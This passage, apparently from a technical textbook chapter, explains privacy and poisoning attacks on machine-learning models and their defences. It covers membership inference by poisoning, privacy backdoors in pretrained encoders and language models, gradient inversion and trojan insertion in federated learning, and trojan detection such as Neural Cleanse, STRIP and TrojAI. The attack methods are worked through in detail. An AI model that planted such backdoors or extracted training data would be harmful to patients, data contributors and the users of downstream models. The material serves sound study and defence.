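Suppose the attacker wants to know whether a certain scan, correctly labelled "healthy", is in the dataset. The attacker adds one copy labelled "healthy", one copy labelled "collapsed", and a nearly identical scan also labelled "collapsed", and then only has to query the finished model with the original scan. If the real record is absent, the three nearest neighbours are the attacker's own records, and the model returns "collapsed" by two votes to one. If the real record is present, it replaces the near-copy among the three, and the model returns "healthy" by two votes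 to one.

The poisoned examples have to make the model's answer depend as much as possible on whether the real record is in the training data. Adding many correctly labelled copies of the scan would not work, because the model would then classify it correctly with or without the real record.

The same principle works on neural networks, although they don't decide by a simple vote. Tramèr and colleagues added eight poisoned pictures for each target to CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. At a setting that wrongly flagged one in a thousand pictures from outside the training set, the attack identified 59% of the targeted training pictures, up from 7% without poison. In a test on text, the researchers hid a six-digit number in the training data. An attacker needed a median of 9,018 guesses to recover it from the unpoisoned model and 230 after adding 64 poisoned sentences.

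The attacker adds the data once and then only needs to query the model, so any contributor to a shared dataset could try this. Membership inference still requires a copy of the victim's record. The researchers also did not try to hide the poisoned data, and someone checking the labels might notice several copies of one scan with conflicting diagnoses.

A contributor who controls half the training data can poison it to weaken the privacy of everyone else's records at once. One such attack cut the error rate of membership inference by a factor of eight across all the other party's records. This matters for encrypted joint training, in which organisations train a model together without seeing one another's data, because a participant can follow the protocol and still learn about the others' records by contributing poisoned data.

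### Pretrained models built to capture fine-tuning data

The publisher of a pretrained model can go further and build the leak into the weights. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, showed how a tampered model can record the data that developers later fine-tune it on. Take a single unit in the network that computes

h = max(0, w · x + b)

from an input x. When the unit is active, the gradients for its weights and for the number b are

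∂L/∂w = δx and ∂L/∂b = δ

so one training step with step size η changes w by −ηδx and b by −ηδ. Dividing the first change by the second gives x exactly. The attacker published the original w and b, and can read the new values from the fine-tuned model.

The weights of an ordinary fine-tuned network reveal little about individual records, because thousands of records change the same weights and their effects mix. Feng and Tramèr set the weights before fine-tuning so that a unit responds to very few inputs and shuts off after capturing the first one, which keeps later training from overwriting the stored record. They built these units into several kinds of model, including the transformers used for language, and recovered individual fine-tuning records.

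For the hospitals, the attacker would be whoever published the encoder. After the hospitals release their model, the attacker downloads it and compares its weights with the encoder's original weights. Freezing the encoder would defeat a trap inside it, because frozen weights don't change during training and so can't store the data, but it would also preserve any trojan there.

An attacker who releases a language model can later recover data used to fine-tune it without having the fine-tuned weights. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models before release so that, after someone else fine-tuned them, they would repeat the fine-tuning prompts on request. By querying a fine-tuned model, the researchers could recover up to 76.3% of 5,000 prompts word for word. A company that fine-tunes such a model on its customers' questions and offers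 it as a chatbot could expose those questions even if it never publishes the weights.

*Transpose Attack* (Amit, Levy and Mirsky, 2023) describes how the person who trains a model can use it to steal the training data. This person is allowed to work with sensitive data inside a secure system but to take out only the finished model. A layer of the model multiplies its input by a table of weights, W. Swapping the table's rows and columns gives Wᵀ, which carries numbers in the opposite direction, so one set of weights can do two jobs. The thief trains the model to classify scans when it runs forwards and to reproduce stored scans, one for each code number, when it runs backwards. The researchers hid tens of thousands of images this way. Ordinary tests run the model only forwards, so they would find a working classifier and miss the hidden images.

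### What differential privacy guarantees

Most defences against these attacks rest on experiments, and a better attack can overturn them, as Smith and colleagues found. Differential privacy offers a mathematical limit instead. Let M be a training procedure that includes some randomness. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for any set S of possible results,

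P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

If ε is small, training would have been almost as likely to produce the same model without any particular patient's record. The number δ allows for a chance that the limit fails, and developers set it very low.

Take ε = 1 and δ = 0, and suppose an attacker thinks it equally likely that a patient is or isn't in the training data. Seeing the model can multiply the odds by at most e, about 2.72. Odds of 1 to 1 become at most 2.72 to 1, and the attacker's certainty is at most

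e / (1 + e) ≈ 0.73

or 73%. An attacker who started at 1% could get no further than about 2.7%. The limit weakens quickly as ε grows.

| ε (with δ = 0 and even odds at the start) | Highest possible certainty |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 2 | 88% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, including the weights, and it also holds for poisoned datasets. To achieve it, the training program shortens every record's gradient gᵢ to a maximum length C, adds the gradients of a batch together, and adds random noise before it changes the weights:

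g = (1/B) [ Σ gᵢ min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise ]

No single record can then move the weights far, and the noise hides the small effect it does have. The noise doesn't grow with the batch size B, so developers with more data lose less accuracy.

Differential privacy protects individual records but does not hide facts about a group. It would not stop someone from learning that a gene affects warfarin doses and using this to infer a patient's genotype from a known dose. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy did little against their inversion attack, even at ε = 0.1. They tested this on handwritten digits, where the attack recovers the general shape of a numeral, and removing any single record would not change that shape.

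The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If a patient has 30 scans and the guarantee covers one scan at a time with ε = 1 and δ = 0, the limit for the patient is e³⁰, which is practically no protection. To protect the patient, the hospitals would have to count all of a patient's scans as one record and add more noise.

### The cost of private training

In the warfarin study, Fredrikson and colleagues simulated clinical trials with differentially private dosing models. At ε of 1 or less, the attacker could no longer predict the gene accurately. But at ε of 5 or less, the noise worsened some doses enough to raise patients' risk of death and other serious harm, up to 1.26 times the risk with the fixed starting dose that doctors already used. No value of ε gave both privacy and safe treatment. The study, from 2014, used training data from 2,644 patients, and newer methods with more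 data can do better.

Differential privacy still makes language models much less capable. Google pretrained VaultGemma (2025), a model with a billion weights, entirely with differential privacy, with ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google found no sign that the model had memorised its training text, but describes it as about as capable as ordinary models from about five years earlier. The guarantee covers sequences rather than people, so a fact that appears in many sequences has less protection.

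Developers can lose less accuracy by pretraining on public data without noise and using differential privacy only for fine-tuning. De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, reached 86.7% accuracy on ImageNet this way with ε = 8, about four points below the best non-private model of the time. As the table above shows, ε = 8 guarantees little in the worst case. Developers accept such values because known attacks usually reveal far less than the guarantee allows. Feng and Tramèr showed that a tampered pretrained model can bring an attack close to that limit, so a loose guarantee is safe only if the developer trusts the model's publisher.

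Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Considerations for Differentially Private Learning with Large-Scale Public Pretraining*, object to calling a model private when it is pretrained on public web data and then fine-tuned with differential privacy. People put things on the web without agreeing to have a model memorise them, and some private information is online because somebody else leaked it. Private fine-tuning gives these people no protection. Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that results on standard benchmarks carry over to sensitive fields, because web data contains many images like those in ImageNet but far fewer like hospital scans.

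The objection is reasonable for the hospitals, because fine-tuning with differential privacy would protect their patients if the guarantee covered each patient rather than each scan and ε were small. It would not protect the people whose photographs the university took from the web. Web pictures also teach an encoder little about lungs, so the model would have to learn more during private fine-tuning from a small number of scans, and the added noise reduces accuracy most when there is little data.

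## Attacks and defences when organisations train a model together

The three hospitals exchange only weight updates, but anyone who sees a hospital's updates may be able to reconstruct its scans from them. A hospital, or an intruder on its network, can also use its updates to put a trojan in the shared model. The defences are hard to combine because the best-known way to keep updates private also stops anyone from inspecting them for trojans.

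### One round of federated learning

A server coordinates the training. At the start of round t it sends every participant the current weights, w(t). Participant i trains the model on its own data, arrives at its own weights wᵢ, and sends back the difference Δᵢ = wᵢ − w(t), which is its update. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, write the server's next step as

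w(t+1) = w(t) + (η/n) Σ Δᵢ

where n is the number of participants in the project and η sets how far the model moves in a round. If all three hospitals take part and η is 1, the new weights are the average of the hospitals' versions. A project with thousands of phones works in the same way, except that the server picks a small random group for each round and may need a larger η for their updates to have any effect.

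A participant can take a single training step and send the gradient, or take many steps and send the total change. *SoK* (Du, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives the number of steps as EN/B for a participant that goes through N records E times in batches of B. A hospital that goes through 900 scans twice in batches of 30 takes 60 steps and sends the server only the total change.

### Reading a record out of a gradient

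The publisher of a tampered encoder can recover a training record by dividing one weight change by another. A server can sometimes do the same with an honest model. Take a unit that multiplies its input x by weights w and adds a number b, called the bias. Let x be (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and let the error signal δ, the rate at which the loss changes with the unit's output, be −0.4. The participant's gradients are

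∂L/∂w = δx = (−0.08, −0.32, −0.20)

∂L/∂b = δ = −0.4

and dividing the first by the second returns (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), the exact input. The server doesn't need to know the error signal or the record's label.

A batch of two records makes this harder. If the second record is (0.9, 0.1, 0.5) with an error signal of −0.1, the two weight gradients add up to (−0.17, −0.33, −0.25) and the two bias gradients to −0.5. Dividing the first sum by the second now gives (0.34, 0.66, 0.50), a blend of four parts of the first record to one of the second. Other units in the layer give different blends, which can help an attacker separate the records, but this gets harder as the batch grows.

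The division also works only on a layer of this type, and it recovers the input to that layer. Most image models begin with convolutions, which apply the same small set of weights across the whole picture and so mix contributions from many places. Du and colleagues conclude that a server following the rules can use such equations to recover only a single picture, and only from a shallow network.

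### Gradient matching

In 2019 Zhu and colleagues introduced a more general attack, gradient matching. The server has the model, so it can calculate the gradient that any made-up picture would produce. It starts with random noise, compares the resulting gradient with the gradient g that the hospital sent, and changes the picture to bring the two closer. After thousands of repetitions it has an approximate solution to

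x* = argmin over x of ‖∇L(x, y) − g‖²

The original attack searched for the label y at the same time, but later researchers found that a server can often work out the labels from the gradient first. According to Valadi, Beerens and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning*, this is usually easy unless an update mixes several examples of the same class. The hospitals' model has only two classes, so any batch of three or more scans includes at least two of the same class.

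Zhu's public code attacked small, simple networks. A year later Geiping and colleagues recovered larger pictures from ResNets, a widely used family of image models, by minimising

1 − cos(∇L(x, y), g) + λ TV(x)

The cosine compares the directions of the two gradients and ignores their lengths. Total variation (TV) sums the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it penalises noisy pictures. Most later attacks use this objective with extra information about the data or the model.

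### Disputed results on images

Valadi and colleagues tested how well gradient matching works on five modern image models at their normal resolution. They gave the attacker every advantage, including batches of one picture and known labels. Only one model, Swin-T, leaked anything recognisable, and that was limited to rough shapes and colours. With a second picture in the batch, the reconstruction was almost entirely noise.

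Small design choices strongly affected whether the attack worked. In ResNet-18, it recovered recognisable content when normalisation (a step that rescales a layer's numbers) came before each convolution, but failed when normalisation came after. The second version was also vulnerable if the participant calculated its update with fixed normalisation values instead of values from the current batch.

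Five of the seven researchers work for Scaleout Systems, a federated-learning company, but they state the limits of their results. They tested one target image per setting and judged success partly by eye. They also warn that medical projects often use small networks and low-resolution images, similar to the set-ups they found vulnerable. The results therefore give the hospitals little reassurance.

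Du and colleagues also call gradient inversion "constrained, fragile, and easily defensible". They found that it worked only early in training, became much harder as participants took more steps between updates, and failed when participants processed their gradients in simple ways, such as storing them at lower precision.

In *Boosting Gradient Leakage Attacks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that only the true picture probably fits a given gradient, because a gradient usually contains far more numbers than a picture, and that earlier attacks failed to find that picture. Other researchers had supposed that many different pictures produce nearly the same gradient, so the attacker can't tell which is real. Fan and colleagues tested an older attack by other researchers, which stalled at a gradient distance of 0.15 to 0.2. When they added visible noise to the true picture, its gradient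 moved by less than 0.1, so the attack had not come close to a match. Their own attack, FedLeak, matches only selected parts of the gradient and adds a penalty that steadies the search. They report faithful reconstructions in settings taken from published projects and industrial software.

Researchers disagree about whether attacks fail because the gradient lacks the necessary information or because the attackers search badly. Fan and colleagues' evidence of stalled searches comes from a small network, and the uniqueness theorem they cite covers networks that begin with fully connected layers, so neither proves that data can be recovered from a large image model's gradients. Valadi and colleagues started the search from a partly blurred-out copy of the real picture mixed with noise, and for three models the result was only as good as the starting point. They take this as support for missing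 information, but a search that can't make progress would give the same result. Failed attacks therefore don't prove that a project's data is safe, because someone may find a better search.

### Text and adapters

Text is harder to recover than pictures, because an attacker can't adjust a token a little at a time as it can a pixel, and the number of possible sentences is enormous. But the tokens come from a fixed list, and newer attacks exploit this. A language model turns each token into a row of numbers, and these rows form the input X to the first layer. With Y for the layer's output, the weight gradient is

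∇L(W) = Xᵀ ∇L(Y)

Every column of this gradient is a linear combination of the rows in X. The server can check every token in the vocabulary to see whether it could have contributed to these combinations. This check becomes less effective as the batch grows, because enough tokens can combine to produce almost any column.

*SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) gets further by assembling candidate sentences from the likely tokens. It calculates each sentence's gradient and chooses the small set of sentences whose gradients add up most closely to the one the participant sent. The table shows results for GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights. The ROUGE-L scores run from 0 to 100 and measure how much of the original wording the reconstruction contains in the right order.

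| Text | Attack | Batch of 4 | Batch of 8 | Batch of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | DAGER (2024) | 58.4 | 39.2 | 31.6 |
| Film reviews | SOMP | 89.3 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
| Short sentences | DAGER (2024) | 92.9 | 87.8 | 84.8 |
| Short sentences | SOMP | 96.3 | 94.5 | 89.7 |

The newer attack still recovered meaningful text from batches of 128, and a substantial amount when participants took several training steps before sending an update. Li and Li did not test it against full differential privacy.

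Organisations that fine-tune a large language model together often exchange only adapters, which are much smaller than the model. These smaller updates can still reveal training text. In *Reconstructing Training Data from Adapter-based Federated Large Language Models*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) recovered text almost perfectly from batches of up to 128. Their attack depends on an adapter placed directly after the layer that converts tokens to numbers, and they say that it doesn't directly apply to other kinds of lightweight fine-tuning. *MineGrad* (2026) covers LoRA adapters and reports near-perfect recovery from two families of older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, though recovery was worse for longer texts.

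For images, small updates seem to help the defender. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) explains that LoRA gives the attacker less gradient information, so more images could have produced it. Its attack uses a pretrained image generator to narrow down the candidates, but an attacker may not have a generator that suits chest X-rays.

### Dishonest servers and participants

In all these attacks, the server runs the training properly and only studies what it receives. A dishonest server can also tamper with the model it sends out. Du and colleagues describe one method that inserts a very large layer at the front of the model, with weights chosen so that different records activate different units. Each unit's gradient then comes from one record, and the division described above recovers that record even from a large batch. Another method changes the last layer so that a batch's gradient reflects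 only the attacker's target record.

Participants can detect such tampering if they look for it, because it requires an odd model structure or drastic changes to the weights. The hospitals could agree on the model's design beforehand and have their software reject any other, though this would not catch a server that changed only the weights.

A participant can also learn about the others' data, since it receives the joint model in every round. Hallaji and colleagues describe an attack in which a participant trains an image generator against the joint model and sends misleading updates, which lead the honest participants to reveal more in their own updates. The generated images resemble the others' data statistically, so the attack is closer to model inversion than to recovering a particular patient's scan.

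### Installing a trojan through an update

A participant that trains on poisoned data and sends an ordinary update usually achieves little, because averaging dilutes the trojan and later rounds erase it. Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that the participant can compensate by enlarging its update.

Take one weight of the hospitals' model with a current value of 0.50. The attacker has trained a version with a trojan in which this weight is 0.80. Training is nearly finished, so the honest hospitals send small updates of +0.01 and −0.01. If the attacker sends the true difference of 0.30, the new weight is

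0.50 + (0.01 − 0.01 + 0.30)/3 = 0.60

If the attacker first multiplies the difference by three, it is

0.50 + (0.01 − 0.01 + 0.90)/3 = 0.80

The attacker can apply the same multiplication to every weight at once, which replaces the joint model with the attacker's. In general, the attacker multiplies by n/η. The method works best late in training, when the honest participants' updates are small or cancel out.

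Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on small pictures with 100 participants, of whom the server chose ten per round. The trojan made the model classify certain cars, such as those with racing stripes, as birds. Since the trigger was a natural feature of the scene, nobody had to alter a picture when the model was in use. After one attacker sent a single update, multiplied by 100, the attack success rate immediately rose to almost 100% and then gradually declined. The model's ordinary accuracy didn't suffer. In a repeated attack, an attacker who controlled 1% of the participants did as well as one who controlled 20% but only poisoned their data.

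In a second test, a model suggested the next word to 83,293 simulated users. Eight attackers were enough to make it suggest their chosen word about half the time. Data poisoning alone needed far more attackers for the same effect, though the paper gives the number as 400 in one place and as 2.5% of participants, or about 2,080, in another.

Trojans with rare triggers lasted longest, because the honest participants' data seldom changed the weights involved. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) calls model replacement highly effective but less realistic than sending poisoned updates over many rounds. *Curse or Redemption?* (2021) found that multiplying the updates by five or ten raised the attack success rate only slightly and made the model less accurate. These findings are good reasons not to expect the 2018 results everywhere, but the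 hospitals' project is unusually favourable to an attacker, who takes part in every round and needs to multiply the updates by only three.

### Clipping, trimmed means and Krum

A server with access to the individual updates can limit the damage by combining them differently. Suppose four honest hospitals send updates of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 for one weight, which average 0.0275, and an attacker sends 1.50.

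Clipping shortens any update that exceeds a maximum length C, much as differentially private training does with gradients. With C at 0.05, the attacker's 1.50 becomes 0.05. The trimmed mean sorts the values for each weight, discards the k highest and k lowest, and averages the rest. To tolerate f attackers among n participants, Krum adds up each update's squared distances to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps only the update with the lowest total. Here n is 5 and f is 1, so each total covers two neighbours. The update of 0.02 has the lowest total, 0.0002, whereas the attacker's is more than 4.

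| Rule | Resulting change to the weight |
|---|---|
| Ordinary average | 0.322 |
| Clipping at 0.05 | 0.032 |
| Trimmed mean, one value removed at each end | 0.033 |
| Krum | 0.020 |

All three rules work well against this clumsy attacker. But three hospitals couldn't use Krum, because with f = 1 the number of neighbours would be zero. They could use a trimmed mean, but it would keep only the middle value for each weight and discard two thirds of the values they sent.

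A careful attacker stays within the rules. Bagdasaryan and colleagues' attacker trains the trojaned model to minimise

α L(task) + (1 − α) L(anomaly)

The first term is low when the model performs both its normal task and the trojan's, and the second is low when the update looks normal to the server's detector. If the server only checks the length of updates, the attacker can train freely and then scale the update to just under the limit. Clipping therefore prevents an attacker from replacing the model in one round, but the attacker can still change it a little each round. *CRFL* (2021) offers a certified defence against trojans, but it assumes that each attacker attacks only once and that they all attack in the same round.

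Krum can even strengthen an attack, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues exploited this. If Krum selects the attacker's update, no honest updates remain to dilute it.

### Honest hospitals that look like attackers

These rules assume that honest updates resemble one another, which is least true in the projects that benefit most from joint training. Suppose one of the five hospitals treats only children. Children's chests look different from adults', so the model makes more mistakes on their scans, and the hospital's honest update for our weight is 0.30. The other honest hospitals send 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and the attacker, who knows what is normal, sends 0.06. The trimmed mean discards the children's hospital's update and keeps the attacker's. Clipping at 0.05 reduces both updates to 0.05, giving them equal influence. Krum selects 0.02 and discards both. Whichever rule the server uses, the finished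 model will probably do worse on children.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues argue that this problem is built into federated learning because the method is meant to learn from people with unusual data. A server that accepts a wide range of honest updates will also accept malicious updates that fall within that range. They add that median-based rules greatly reduce the accuracy of complex models when participants' data differ.

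Odd updates are easier to investigate in a consortium of hospitals than in a network of phones, because the consortium's members know one another. The server's operator can call the hospital and ask whether something harmless, such as having a children's ward, explains the update, but only if somebody can see that update.

### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation lets the server learn the sum of the updates and nothing else about them. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 3, 5 and 1. A and B share the number 40, A and C share −12, and B and C share 7. If the first hospital in each pair adds the number and the second subtracts it, A sends 31, B sends −28 and C sends 6. The random numbers cancel when the server adds these together, so it gets 9, the sum of the original updates.

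A sends 3 + 40 − 12 = 31

B sends 5 − 40 + 7 = −28

C sends 1 + 12 − 7 = 6

The server adds these up and gets 9, which is also 3 + 5 + 1, because the secret numbers cancel out. Real systems do this for every weight and draw the secret numbers from such a large range that a single masked value reveals nothing. They also need a way to remove the leftover secret numbers when a participant disconnects partway through a round.

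An attacker who sees only the sum of the participants' gradients in effect sees the gradient of one large batch. This makes inversion harder, but perhaps not hard enough to protect text. If eight organisations each contribute the gradient of 16 documents, the average is the gradient of a batch of 128, a size at which Li and Li could still recover meaningful text. The attacker would not learn directly which organisation a document came from.

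The protection also depends on the number of participants and how the server behaves. Each hospital can work out the sum of the updates from the new joint weights, so if A and B conspire, they can subtract their own updates and obtain C's exactly. Fan and colleagues point out that a dishonest server may be able to send specially made weights that remove the other participants' gradients from the sum, leaving only the victim's.

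Secure aggregation doesn't protect against trojans. The server can't clip, trim or compare updates that it can't see, and if the joint model has a trojan, nobody can tell who put it there. Bagdasaryan and colleagues conclude that secure aggregation makes their attack easier. *Curse or Redemption?* disagrees, saying that privacy protections, including secure aggregation, make it difficult to enlarge an update. Differentially private training does make this difficult because it clips each contribution, but with secure aggregation alone, an attacker can multiply its update before adding the masks that hide it.

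### Checking updates without seeing them

One proposed solution is for participants to prove that their updates obey the rules. The hospital sends a commitment, a coded version of its update that hides the contents and that the hospital can't later change. It then sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed update is no longer than C without revealing anything else about it. The server includes the update in the sum if the proof is valid. This restores clipping under secure aggregation and would stop an attacker from multiplying an update by 100. The extra computation it requires grows with the number of weights. The proof shows only that the update is short, so the patient attacker who stays under the limit every round still passes.

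More complex checks, such as comparing all the updates with one another, are easier with trusted hardware. Some processors can set aside a protected area, called an enclave, whose contents the computer's owner can't read. The processor signs a hash of the program running there, so each hospital can confirm that the enclave is running the agreed program before sending anything. The program decrypts the updates, applies a trimmed mean or any other test, and releases only the new joint weights.

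Testing updates inside an enclave largely resolves the conflict between privacy and inspection, but the hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to extract secrets from enclaves. The enclave also doesn't make the tests more accurate. A program running inside one is just as likely to mistake a children's hospital for an attacker, and nobody outside can inspect the update to correct the mistake.

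Differential privacy can partly address both problems. If the server or the participants clip whole updates and add noise, each participant has limited influence on the model, and the model reveals less about them. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that this partly reduced the effect of their attack but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### A Swedish heart-failure project

In a pilot project in Sweden, two healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would be readmitted to hospital. The Swedish Authority for Privacy Protection reviewed the project and reported in 2023 that the weights each provider trained might contain sensitive information. It considered gradient inversion difficult but thought one provider could use it to reconstruct private information from the other. According to Valadi and colleagues, this led the providers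 not to extend the project. The only protection Valadi and colleagues mention is that the providers did not share their patient records with each other.

The regulator's caution was reasonable because the project used tables of patient data, and Valadi and colleagues say their reassuring results on images may not apply to other kinds of data. A neural network for tables often begins with a kind of layer whose input an attacker can recover by simple division, at least when a batch contains only one patient.

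Secure aggregation would have hidden each provider's updates from the server but not from the other provider, because with two participants each can subtract its own update from the sum to recover the other's. An enclave has the same limitation, since both providers receive the new joint weights. The providers could have recruited more participants or added enough noise for differential privacy, which would probably have made the predictions less accurate. Valadi and colleagues report that Swedish policy has since become more favourable to federated learning, provided that each project assesses its own risks.

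## Testing a downloaded model for trojans and removing them

Suppose the three hospitals want to test the laboratory's encoder for trojans before they build on it. They have its weights and a few hundred scans whose labels they trust, but not the laboratory's training data, so they can't filter that data for poisoned examples. A malware scan wouldn't detect a trojan in the weights. Most people who download a model are in the same position. They can try to reconstruct a trigger, compare the weights with those of other models, or observe how the model responds to inputs. If they find or suspect a trojan, they can try to remove it.

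### Searching for a trigger one class at a time

The best-known test for image classifiers comes from *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019). Making a clean model classify every picture as a stop sign normally takes a large change to the pictures. If adding a small sticker to any picture is enough, the model has learned a shortcut from the sticker to the "stop sign" label.

The tester treats each class t in turn as the attacker's possible target and searches for the smallest trigger that would lead there. A trigger has two parts, a pattern Δ and a mask m. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the pattern covers the original picture x:

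x′ = (1 − m) x + m Δ

The tester then looks for the m and Δ that minimise

average of ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ Σ mᵢ

The first term averages the loss ℓ over the tester's clean pictures. This loss is low when the model f assigns the altered versions to class t. The second term is the size of the mask, so the search favours small triggers. The program adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger still works on more than 99% of the pictures.

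This gives one trigger size s for every class. To decide whether any is abnormally small, the tester takes the median size M, works out how far each size is from M, and takes the median of those distances (the MAD). The anomaly index of class t is

|s_t − M| / (1.4826 × MAD)

and the tester flags a class if its trigger is smaller than the median and its index is above 2. Suppose seven classes have trigger sizes of 90, 95, 98, 100, 105, 110 and 20 pixels. The median is 98 and the MAD is 7, so the class with the 20-pixel trigger has an index of 78/10.4, or 7.5. No other class exceeds 1.2.

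Wang and colleagues tried this on six trojaned models for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an index above 3, and the matching clean models were all below 2. The test also flagged some classes that the trojans didn't target, including 23 in a model that recognised 1,283 people. Wang and colleagues don't regard this as a problem, because those classes are unusually easy to attack and the user can patch them too. That is fair if the user only wants a safer model, but a flagged class would be poor grounds for accusing a publisher of planting a trojan.

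The reconstructed trigger may differ from the attacker's. In four of the models, it appeared in the same place as the attacker's. In the other two, where the attackers had designed their triggers to excite particular neurons, the search found a different pattern that was six to eleven times smaller and still set off the trojan.

### Trojans that this search misses

The search relies on the trigger being small, looking the same every time and working on any picture. Wang, Mei and colleagues point out in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that the search fails when the trigger is a visual style applied to the whole image. Zhu, Ning and colleagues studied poisoning that makes a model misclassify a few chosen pictures without any trigger, so there is nothing for the search to reconstruct.

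The outlier test also needs plenty of classes, most of them clean, but the hospitals' finished model has only two. The median of two trigger sizes lies halfway between them, so both classes always have an index of 1/1.4826, or 0.67. The test could never flag this model, however small one of the triggers was. The hospitals would instead have to compare their trigger sizes with those of similar models they knew to be clean. The encoder alone has no classes, so they couldn't run the test on it until they added a last layer.

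### Blending pictures while the model is in use

A tester can also try to detect the trigger when the attacker uses it. *STRIP* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2019) blends each incoming picture with other pictures and compares the model's predictions. The predictions for a handwritten 8 blended with a 5, a 3 and then a 0 should vary, but if the 8 carries a trigger for "7", the model keeps predicting "7".

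The method measures this variation as entropy. With N blended copies and yₙᵢ for the probability that the model gives class i for copy n, the entropy of the incoming picture is

H = (1/N) Σₙ ( −Σᵢ yₙᵢ log₂ yₙᵢ )

The entropy H is 0 if the model assigns all probability to one class for every copy, and 1 if it always splits the probability equally between two classes. The operator measures H for ordinary pictures, picks a threshold that rejects a tolerable share of them, such as 1%, and treats any picture with a lower H as an attack. The operator doesn't need access to the weights or knowledge of the trigger.

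At a false-alarm rate of 1%, STRIP caught all 2,000 pictures with triggers in tests on traffic signs and on small photographs. Gao and colleagues write that this setting always kept missed attacks below 1%, but their table shows 1.85% for one trigger on handwritten digits. STRIP also handled large triggers, which can defeat the search for a small one. Ten blended copies were enough in the traffic-sign test, and the check took about 1.3 times as long as classifying the picture.

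STRIP has trouble with a trigger that works only on certain classes. Gao and colleagues planted one that succeeded on 98.2% of pictures from seven classes and on few from the others. The attacked pictures differed in entropy from clean ones, but an operator who had never seen an attacked picture wouldn't know where to set the threshold. The hospitals would also need to blend in scans of collapsed lungs. If they blended a clearly healthy scan only with other healthy scans, the model would probably still classify it as healthy, and the low entropy could resemble an attack.

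### Comparing a model's weights with those of known models

A tester can also train a classifier that takes models as input. The tester collects many models, some clean and some with trojans that the tester planted, and trains the classifier to use their weights to tell which ones have trojans. The neurons in a layer can swap places without changing what the model does, so two equivalent models can list their weights in different orders. The tester can handle this by sorting the weights first.

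Checking a new model this way is fast because it doesn't require running the model on any input. But the models in the collection have to resemble the one being tested, so someone who downloads an unusual model to avoid the expense of training would have to train dozens of similar ones.

### The TrojAI programme

The largest test of these methods was TrojAI, a programme begun in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes its results. Teams from companies and universities built detectors, and NIST trained 19,264 models to test the detectors on, about half of which had trojans.

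Each round had its own task. NIST published a set of training models, which the teams used to develop their detectors. Each team submitted its detector as a self-contained software package, and NIST ran it on hidden models in a virtual machine with no internet connection and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. Because the teams never saw the hidden models, they could not inspect them by hand or adjust their detectors during the test. These conditions are much closer to a downloader's than those in the usual research paper, where the same people plant the trojan and look for it.

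The rounds started with small image classifiers and ended with language models of up to 9 billion weights. As the models grew, NIST could supply fewer of them.

| Round | Training models | Test models |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 1,000 | 100 |
| Sentiment of text, March 2021 | 1,656 | 504 |
| Question answering, August 2023 | 120 | 240 |
| Pretrained language models, April 2024 | 12 | 12 |
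| Instruction-following language models, October 2024 | 11 | 136 |

The main score, ROC-AUC, is the chance that a detector rates a random trojaned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. In the April 2024 round, four teams scored 1.

NIST admitted a trojaned model to that round only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. Reese and colleagues later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on 12 models whose triggers were less reliable. Their scores varied widely, and the worst was about as good as guessing. Detectors did better in a similar check on the question-answering round, where the typical detector lost less than 0.05. Both the perfect scores and the low ones are imprecise because so few language models were tested, but the perfect scores don't extend to every trojan an attacker might find useful.

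Reese and colleagues conclude that reconstructing triggers was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, though it requires a lot of computation. Weight analysis did best on small models with a good reference collection. Combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. Many detectors were fitted too closely to one round and performed worse after changes as minor as a different learning rate.

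False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had what the report calls natural trojans, which are shortcuts learned from ordinary data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker can exploit these shortcuts much like a planted trigger, so a detector that flags one has found a real weakness, even though nobody planted it.

False alarms also matter more in practice than they did in TrojAI, where half the models had trojans. Suppose one model in 1,000 on a hub has a trojan, and a detector flags 90% of the models with trojans and 5% of those without. Among 100,000 models, it would flag 90 with trojans and 4,995 without, so fewer than 2% of its warnings would be correct.

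### Why language models are harder to test

A classifier with ten classes needs ten searches, but a language model can output any text, so there is no short list of targets. The trojan's behaviour may not even involve a fixed output. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a trojan that makes a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggests. The output is different for each question, so a search for one suspicious sentence would miss it.

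The inputs are also harder to search, because a program can't adjust tokens gradually as it can pixels. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² possible five-token triggers.

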